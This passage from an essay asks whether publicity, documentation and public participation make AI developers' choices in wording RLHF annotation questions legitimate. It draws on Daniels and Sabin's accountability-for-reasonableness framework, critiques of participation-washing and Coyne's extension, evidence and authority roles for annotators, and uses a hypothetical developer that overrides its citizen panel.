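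There is better evidence that participation reveals priorities that developers had neglected. Impartiality stands out in three exercises that used very different methods. It was one of the main differences between the public's list and Anthropic's. In STELA, 21% of the classifications researchers gave participants' rules were for impartiality, compared with none for the published rules of Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2. And 18% of the people in PRISM objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users. STELA's conversations were about prejudice, so impartiality was bound to come up, and none of the three samples represents the world. But the way researchers framed the tasks is unlikely to be the only cause of all three results.

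Developers don't yet know whether acting on such priorities makes a model better for the people who raised them. Bergman and colleagues write that it "remains to be seen" whether rules developed with communities reduce harm more effectively than developers' rules. Klingefjord and colleagues had not finished training a model on their participants' values when they published. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, writing in 2026, found only one attempt at a more participatory form of Constitutional AI, the one with 1,002 Americans.

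None of these studies compared annotators' answers to a developer's questions with their answers to affected people's questions, and then trained a model on each set of answers. A good experiment would also include a third set of questions, which the developer wrote after reading a summary of what the affected people cared about. If training on answers to this third set produced the same model behaviour as training on answers to the affected people's own questions, the benefit would have come from listening to their concerns. Letting them choose the words wouldn't have improved the model's behaviour further, though developers might still have other good reasons to do it.

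## Do these norms make the result legitimate or only transparent?

People may have a right to a say in rules that affect them, even if their input doesn't improve the model. If they do, a designer who writes a question alone has left them out, however good the question is. Whether the norms of publicity, documentation and participation fix this depends on what gives anyone the right to decide how an AI system behaves.

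### A right answer and a right to decide

*From General Principles to Procedural Values*, a paper on the ethics of digital health, uses a criminal trial to distinguish a right decision from a legitimate one. You may be sure that a defendant is guilty and still accept a "not guilty" verdict because a proper court reached it fairly. Conversely, someone who locks a real burglar in their cellar has caught the right person but has no authority to imprison him.

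Sending everyone who asks about a five-day fast to a doctor might be the best policy for an assistant even if the company had no right to impose it. Whether the company had that right is a question of normative legitimacy. Perceived legitimacy is different, because people can believe a rigged election was legitimate if they don't know it was rigged.

Discussions of fair procedure often conflate claims about how decisions ought to be made with claims about how people will see them. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a plan for a study of health authorities in England, attributes to Norman Daniels and James Sabin the claims that decisions ought to meet certain conditions and that meeting them will make decisions more legitimate "in the eyes of the individuals affected by them". Researchers can test the second claim with a questionnaire, but they need an argument to support the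 first.

### Lessons from rationing health care

Daniels and Sabin developed the best-known argument of this kind for health systems, which can't pay for every treatment. Some people would give the sickest patients priority, while others would help as many people as possible. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) describes national commissions that some countries appointed to write principles for these choices, and cites criticism that the principles were too general to use. Daniels concludes that people who can't agree on principles may still be able to agree on a fair process.

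Daniels and Sabin's 2008 update, also called *Accountability for reasonableness*, sets four conditions for such a process. Suppose a health authority refuses to pay for an expensive cancer drug.

- Publicity: the authority publishes its decision and the grounds for it.
- Relevance: the grounds are ones that the people affected can agree are relevant. "It extends life by two weeks on average" qualifies, but "these patients rarely vote" doesn't.
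- Revision: a patient can challenge the refusal, for example by pointing to a new trial.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the authority meets the other conditions.

*Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* (Wong, 2020) applies these conditions to algorithms. Wong's main example is COMPAS, American software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, called it fair because a given risk score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. Journalists at ProPublica called it unfair because, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely to have received a medium or high score. No algorithm can satisfy both ideas of fairness except in unrealistic cases, such as perfect prediction. Wong concludes that choosing between them is a political decision. A designer choosing between two defensible questions about fasting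 faces the same kind of decision, which better statistics can't settle.

For AI feedback, the argument would go like this:

1. Reasonable people disagree about how an assistant should behave, and they share no principle that settles the matter.
2. In such cases, a decision is legitimate if a fair procedure produced it.
3. A procedure is fair if it meets Daniels and Sabin's four conditions.
4. A designer who follows the publicity, documentation and participation norms meets those conditions.
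5. The resulting behaviour is therefore legitimate, even for people who dislike it.

The argument breaks down at the claim that following the norms meets the four conditions.

| Condition | What the three norms contribute | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The wording, the rejected alternatives and the reasons | A plain account of who gains and who loses |
| Relevance | Reasons that affected people could accept, and questions they helped to write | A discussion in which people answer one another's reasons |
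| Revision | A dated record that shows critics what to challenge | Anyone who has to hear the challenge |
| Enforcement | Nothing | An outsider who can make the developer comply |

Wong adds to the publicity condition a plain account of who wins and who loses. A statistician can use a record showing that one wording moved answers by 11 points, but a user needs to know that the assistant will now refuse more questions about fasting.

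The missing discussion is harder to add. Wong considers a project in which crowdworkers voted on which facts an algorithm could fairly use, and finds it insufficient because nobody had to give reasons or respond to anyone else's. Most annotation has the same limitation. An annotator who chooses the answer about fasting that advises seeing a doctor never hears from someone who fasts every year, who in turn never hears from someone with an eating disorder. Deliberative polls do better because participants discuss the issue with each other.

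Sources differ on who should enforce the conditions. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, allows for either voluntary or public regulation, while Wong wants public agencies to enforce the conditions on private organisations. Wong's approach suits AI companies better, because a company that regulates itself can stop when the results become inconvenient.

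Critics also doubt that the four conditions are enough for fairness. The relevance condition depends on what "fair-minded" people would accept, but Daniels and Sabin never say exactly who these people are. Wong therefore borrows a stricter test from the philosopher Gabriele Badano, under which decision-makers should look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. When someone has to lose, this means choosing the option that is most acceptable to the people who like it least.

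In the fasting example, instructions might badly hurt a person with an eating disorder, while a religious faster who gets only a suggestion to see a doctor loses some time and may feel insulted. Badano's test therefore seems to favour caution, though the religious faster's complaint becomes much stronger if they go ahead without knowing the warning signs of dehydration. A designer can use the test to identify whose complaints to compare, but comparing them requires knowing what people do after reading each reply.

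### Publishing everything and changing nothing

Critics of transparency and participation start from who controls a decision. Their case against the three norms can be put in four steps:

1. A decision with serious effects on people is legitimate only if they, or others who answer to them, can control it.
2. A developer can disclose its framings, document them and consult the public, then do whatever it likes.
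3. The norms therefore leave control where it was.
4. They make the decision visible without making it legitimate.

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, challenge the assumption that people who can see how a system works can also govern it. One of the ten limits of transparency they describe is that it can have no connection to power. Exposure is supposed to shame people into behaving better, but this works only on those with something to lose. Companies that trade in personal data have survived a great deal of exposure. If bad practices continue after everyone knows about them, the public may become more cynical.

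Disclosure also needs readers who can evaluate it. *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that transparency about government algorithms can make people dependent in new ways, despite its promise to empower them. Elicitation records could easily have this effect, since few users can judge whether a pilot with 400 people per wording was large enough. The rest would have to trust experts, some of whom work for the developer.

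The leak of Meta's chatbot standards shows that disclosure can shift control even when outsiders have no formal veto, since Meta then dropped the passages that allowed its chatbots to flirt with children. But those passages were indefensible, and Reuters was there to scrutinize them. A company that publishes a mildly slanted question about fasting would face much less pressure to change it.

Leaving control with designers also makes mistakes harder to find. In *Nudge and Democracy*, Farrell (2011) summarises an article in which he and Cosma Shalizi object that Thaler and Sunstein give ordinary people no way to comment on or correct the experts who design nudges. Even well-meaning experts then have no systematic way to detect their own errors. Some of Farrell's readers replied that voters can punish a legislature for a bad default as they can for any other bad law. That is a good defence of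 nudges that elected politicians adopt, but it doesn't cover elicitation designers, because annotators and users can't vote them out.

### Participation for show

Organisations can use participation to make a decision look shared. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, such as labelling data, which often goes unacknowledged; participation as consultation, such as attending a short workshop; and participation as justice, which requires a long partnership that benefits both sides. They doubt that companies can easily provide the third.

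Requiring consultation doesn't guarantee that anyone listens. Sloane and colleagues observe that as cities make workshops a condition of planning approval, the workshops can become a performance in which experts ignore what residents tell them. A law that only required AI developers to "consult stakeholders" could have the same result.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to the British Empire, which in the 1920s ruled some colonies through local chiefs and used their involvement to claim legitimacy. The paper also quotes a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates "to participate" but ends with "they profit" instead of "they participate". The American writer Sherry Arnstein similarly called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" in 1969.

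In interviews for *Going public* (2023), two employees of commercial AI laboratories raised participation-washing by name as a worry. Two interviewees also said that companies often invite subject-matter experts instead of laypeople. Expert advice may improve a question about fasting, but a panel of doctors can't consent on behalf of the people who fast. Adding only one layperson may not help much. Daniels discussed two committees on new medical technologies and noted that the cardiac committee's one lay member was less effective than the cancer committee's three.

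Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue in *Beyond Participatory AI* that consultation isn't enough, even if a developer listens carefully and usually does what participants recommend. A benevolent dictator treats people well, but they have no guarantee that this will continue. Participants depend on a developer's goodwill in a similar way if the developer can decide whom to invite, which suggestions count and when to stop asking. Schmidt raised the same concern about nudges that citizens can't control.

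Maas and Moreno Inglés admit that the comparison with a dictator may seem extreme. They want participation with "teeth", and propose that the law require an independent person or body, trained in including stakeholders, to take part in the design process. That party would suggest whom to invite and check that developers took the input seriously. Developers would disclose what participants told them and how they responded, and participants could contest the result. Maas and Moreno Inglés think real control would also include the option to refuse a system altogether, which organisers seldom offer.

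These proposals are sensible but unfinished. The independent party would have a lot of influence over who counts as a stakeholder, so somebody has to decide who appoints it. If it could only report that a developer had ignored people, it would improve transparency but provide little control.

### Does a company need permission?

The argument from control depends on the assumption that a developer needs authority from the public. Newspapers write headlines without asking readers to approve them, and most people think newspapers have the right to do so.

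According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* that participation needs a justification because it is expensive and slow and may lead to worse decisions. Coercion could justify it, as could pervasive effects on people's lives or a system of cooperation that ties people together. Himmelreich thinks AI doesn't create any of these by itself. For example, a court that uses software to set bail was already coercive before it started using the software.

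Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that hospitals, banks and courts now depend on AI so heavily that people can't opt out of living with it. This is true, and it supports public control over what AI may do. But it doesn't show, as they need it to, that the public must approve each question that each company asks its annotators. People can't opt out of the electricity grid either, and most are happy for regulators to set the voltage without a vote.

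A better approach is to ask how easily people can avoid a decision and how much it can hurt them. If a chatbot tells bad jokes, its users can go elsewhere. A job applicant can't avoid the assistant that an employer uses to read applications, so its developer needs a much better justification for its authority. The fasting question falls in between, because the user can look for instructions elsewhere but may not realise that a reply is dangerous.

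### Necessary but not sufficient

There is a natural compromise between the two arguments:

1. When a decision has serious effects that people can't easily avoid, somebody who answers to them must be able to challenge it.
2. Nobody can challenge a framing they don't know about.
3. Knowing about a framing doesn't give anyone the power to change it.
4. The norms are therefore necessary for legitimacy in these cases, but not sufficient.

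The norms are clearly not sufficient for legitimacy, because they lack appeals and enforcement, but it is less clear that all of them are necessary. The US Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 after much political bargaining, and many of the legislators' reasons were not the kind that Daniels and Sabin would ask for. The law still seems legitimate because voters could replace the legislators, courts could review it and a later Congress could repeal it.

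AI companies usually can't rely on institutions like these, so openness matters more for them. Even so, the compromise supports something slightly different from the three norms. An official with the power to object could inspect a record in confidence, so not every detail has to be public. If an elected body decided how developers should ask about risky health advice, affected people wouldn't need to write the question themselves. The argument strictly requires a truthful record and somebody who answers to the affected public, can read the record and can act on it.

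### Three jobs an annotator might have

How much authority a developer needs also depends on how it claims to use people's answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can have.

In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. If the designers disagree with an answer, they can overrule it. In the evidence role, annotators help designers find something out, such as whether a claim is true or what a community considers offensive. Designers who ignore good evidence are being irrational. In the authority role, annotators settle what the system should do because of who they are, so designers have a reason to follow their decision even if they think it is mistaken.

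The wording of a question can suggest one role or another. The prompts in this table are Coyne's examples.

| Prompt | Role it suggests | What designers can do when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| "Which best fits company policy?" | Extension | Overrule the answer |
| "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Evidence about facts | Look for better evidence |
| "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Evidence about a community | Survey the community more carefully |
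| "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Authority | Follow the answer, if the annotators really have authority |

Coyne points out that many prompts fit any of these roles. If annotators are asked to judge whether a reply is "harmful" and nobody tells them which role to take, some may guess what the company thinks and others may give their own view. The developer then averages answers to different questions. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

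The balanced question from the fasting example, "Which reply should the assistant give?", suggests that annotators' answers are authoritative. So does telling annotators that their choices will affect the replies everyone gets. Both are good practice for other reasons, but together they could make annotators think they are deciding the matter. A designer who intends to treat the answers only as evidence should tell annotators so.

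OpenAI was unusually frank about the role of its InstructGPT annotators. As Coyne notes, its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they tended to turn down candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This is a clear case of extension, and it may be elitist, but OpenAI didn't present the result as the public's decision.

Coyne worries about developers who claim to give the public one role but give it another. A company might announce that "people from all walks of life" shaped its assistant after removing everyone who disagreed with its staff. When the assistant hurts someone, the public seems to share the blame, although the company made the decisions. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting "agency laundering" from other philosophers.

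The right role depends on the question. Coyne would let designers decide matters of style, because the company has property rights in its model and a reputation to protect. The evidence role suits questions such as the correct dose of a medicine, or whether a word is offensive to a particular community. The authority role fits best when reasonable people keep disagreeing, no independent standard settles the matter and the decision affects the wider community. Coyne's examples include whether an assistant should take a stance on a political controversy or refuse to discuss it.

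The fasting question needs at least two of these roles. Doctors are the people to ask whether a five-day fast is dangerous for someone with diabetes, since that is a factual matter. Medical training can't settle how far an assistant should respect the wishes of an adult who understands the danger. Coyne recommends separating such questions and collecting feedback on each in a way that suits it. Someone still has to decide how much weight each gets in training, and Coyne accepts that this decision raises the question of authority again.

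### When could annotators have authority?

Accepting a task doesn't by itself give an annotator authority over other people. Coyne thinks a group of annotators might have some authority if they are a random or representative selection of the population, which makes them a kind of "mini-legislature", but the designers probably also have to consent to be bound by them. Designers seldom give this consent explicitly, but Coyne thinks it can show in how they set up the role and write the instructions.

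Annotators can't both have authority and serve as an extension of the designers' judgment. If designers select annotators who agree with them, train annotators on examples with approved answers, or overrule those who deviate, the annotators lose the independence that their authority depends on. If annotators have authority, it also makes little sense to treat disagreement among them as a sign of poor quality, just as legislatures aren't expected to be unanimous.

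Designers set up the whole process, but Coyne argues that annotators can still have authority over them, because an organisation can create a body and then hand over some of its power. Governments do this when they set up independent agencies, including some that supervise the government. Designers can likewise choose the values and the method for combining answers, and then not interfere.

This reply shows that designers can be bound by a process they created. It is less convincing about framing, because designers who choose the question may already have decided much of the answer. In the invented pilot for the fasting task, a change of wording moved the result by 11 points. A designer who knows this and then picks a wording isn't independent of the result, even if they follow the main vote exactly.

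Good documentation makes this problem worse in one respect. It involves testing several wordings and measuring their effects, so designers know which result each wording will probably produce. They could avoid the conflict by letting the representative group choose the wording, or by having someone who hasn't seen the pilot results choose it for reasons written down in advance. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue more broadly in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that asking the public doesn't remove the moral choices from a system's design, because someone still has to decide who has standing, how to elicit their judgments and how to combine them.

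The two conditions also need tightening. Coyne doesn't settle which population the group should represent when an assistant has users in nearly every country. A random sample of Americans has no obvious claim to decide for people in Indonesia. The company's consent is also too easy to withdraw if it is only implied by the instructions. A government that wants to abolish an independent agency usually has to change the law in public, while a company could stop following its annotators without telling anyone. To give annotators real authority, the company should put its consent in writing and make it hard to withdraw.

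### Do openness and participation win acceptance?

Experiments can test whether people *believe* a decision is legitimate. Political scientists have mostly studied this in settings unrelated to AI. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam asked people to judge fictional accounts of decisions in schools. Openness could make people more willing to accept how a decision was made. But meeting behind closed doors and carefully justifying the result afterwards generally worked about as well as opening up the whole process. Full openness worked better only when the discussion people saw came close to an ideal exchange of arguments.

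This suggests that elicitation designers might win nearly as much acceptance by publishing their reasons as by publishing every draft. It also shows that acceptance is a limited measure, because readers often can't tell whether a justification written afterwards is sincere or invented.

Participation also seems to matter. In a randomised field experiment that Esaiasson, Gilljam and Mikael Persson published in 2012, personal involvement did the most to make people see a decision as legitimate. But in annotation, very few of the people affected by an assistant's behaviour can be personally involved in shaping it. A process might be very popular with its 1,000 participants without making the result seem any more legitimate to millions of users.

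Findings on AI are mixed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a German experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich in which people judged AI decisions to be less legitimate than human ones. Decisions in which AI only assisted humans did better than fully automated ones. In a Portuguese survey from the same review, transparency and strong regulation mattered most for building trust in government AI. This fits Daniels and Sabin's view that publicity needs enforcement.

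*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports the views of people who took part in AI-aided group decisions through interviews, voting or both. Among those who could see how others had voted, seeing the vote was the main source of legitimacy. One participant wanted "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass" if their proposal failed. Another said, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". These comments don't show how common each attitude is, but the second reflects a familiar problem, since someone who accepts a procedure only when they win hasn't really accepted it.

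Higher trust doesn't prove that a developer has the right to decide, because trust can rise for reasons unrelated to that right. The landlord in Steffel and colleagues' experiment earned better ratings by explaining his default in advance, but he gained no new right to influence people.

Trust can also fall when a developer rightly discloses a system's drawbacks. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment in which some people read only about the benefits of using AI for tasks such as welfare and bail, while others also read about its opacity. The hypothesis was that people who read about the opacity would feel less in control and trust the government less than people who read about human decision-making. If people do react that way, a government that wants to be trusted has a reason to leave out the drawbacks.

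Perceived legitimacy still matters. A procedure that most informed people reject is probably failing some of them, and one that nobody accepts won't last long. But it is crucial that people are informed. A developer that surveys users about its public consultation should tell a random half of them, in plain words, that the developer was free to ignore the result. If approval is much lower in that half, the other half was approving of a power that participants never had.

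### A developer that can ignore everyone

Suppose a developer called Alder follows all three norms. It publishes every question it asks annotators, along with the rejected wordings, the pilot results and its reasons. For questions about risky health advice, it selects 2,000 people by lot from the 30 countries where it has the most users. They discuss the five-day fast, help write the question and choose the final wording. When they vote, 58% want the assistant to give instructions with warnings. Alder's managers decide that giving instructions could lead to lawsuits, so they train the assistant to send users to a doctor instead, and they publish this reason too.

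Alder is very transparent. Anyone can see what the panel wanted and why the company did something else, which is far more than people can learn about real developers. The managers also haven't passed off their decision as someone else's, since they openly made it themselves.

However, Alder's decision fails Daniels and Sabin's test, mainly because nobody on the panel can appeal and no outsider can make Alder reconsider. Fair-minded people would accept the risk that someone will die as a relevant reason, but what a lawsuit would cost Alder is a weaker one, unless it stands in for that risk.

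In Coyne's terms, the panel was representative, but Alder never agreed to be bound by it, so the panel's members supplied evidence and had no authority. They might reasonably feel misled if the invitation had asked them to "decide" how the assistant should behave. For Maas and Moreno Inglés, Alder always had the power to override the panel, and the override only made that visible. If the managers had agreed with the 58%, the assistant would behave as the panel wished, but the panel would have had no more control than it did.

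Alder could give up some of this power in several ways.

| What Alder could do | What this would add | The remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to follow the panel unless it publishes a good reason not to | A duty to explain each override | Alder judges its own reasons |
| Let an outside reviewer reject those reasons | A check that Alder doesn't control | Someone has to appoint and pay the reviewer |
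| Hear appeals from users and others, and answer by a deadline | A voice for people who weren't on the panel | Organised groups may file most of the appeals |
| Sign a contract that makes the panel's decisions binding for two years | Consent that Alder can't quietly withdraw | The panel may make a harmful decision |

The last difficulty, a serious one, is liability. Suppose Alder has signed the contract, the assistant gives the instructions and a user with an undiagnosed heart condition dies. Alder may blame the panel, but nobody can sensibly sue 2,000 people chosen by lot. Coyne accepts that giving annotators authority spreads responsibility, which may be better kept with the developer so that someone is answerable for harm. Alder could remain liable for what it sells and keep a narrow right to override the panel in cases of severe danger, subject to the outside reviewer. The panel would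 still have real power over most of its questions, though a company could try to describe almost anything as severe danger.

Requiring Alder to follow the majority wouldn't settle what it owes the other 42% either. Daniels and Sabin hold that even a fair process has to respect wider requirements of justice, such as not discriminating. If the panel had voted to help people who fast to lose weight but lecture those who fast for religious reasons, its representative membership wouldn't justify the decision.

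Alder could also take the much cheaper option of ending its panels and stating, as OpenAI's researchers did in 2022, that its assistant reflects the company's own preferences. That statement probably gives Alder all the authority it needs to set the assistant's tone of voice. For an assistant that screens job applicants, the same statement would be honest, but it would give a rejected applicant no reason to accept the result.
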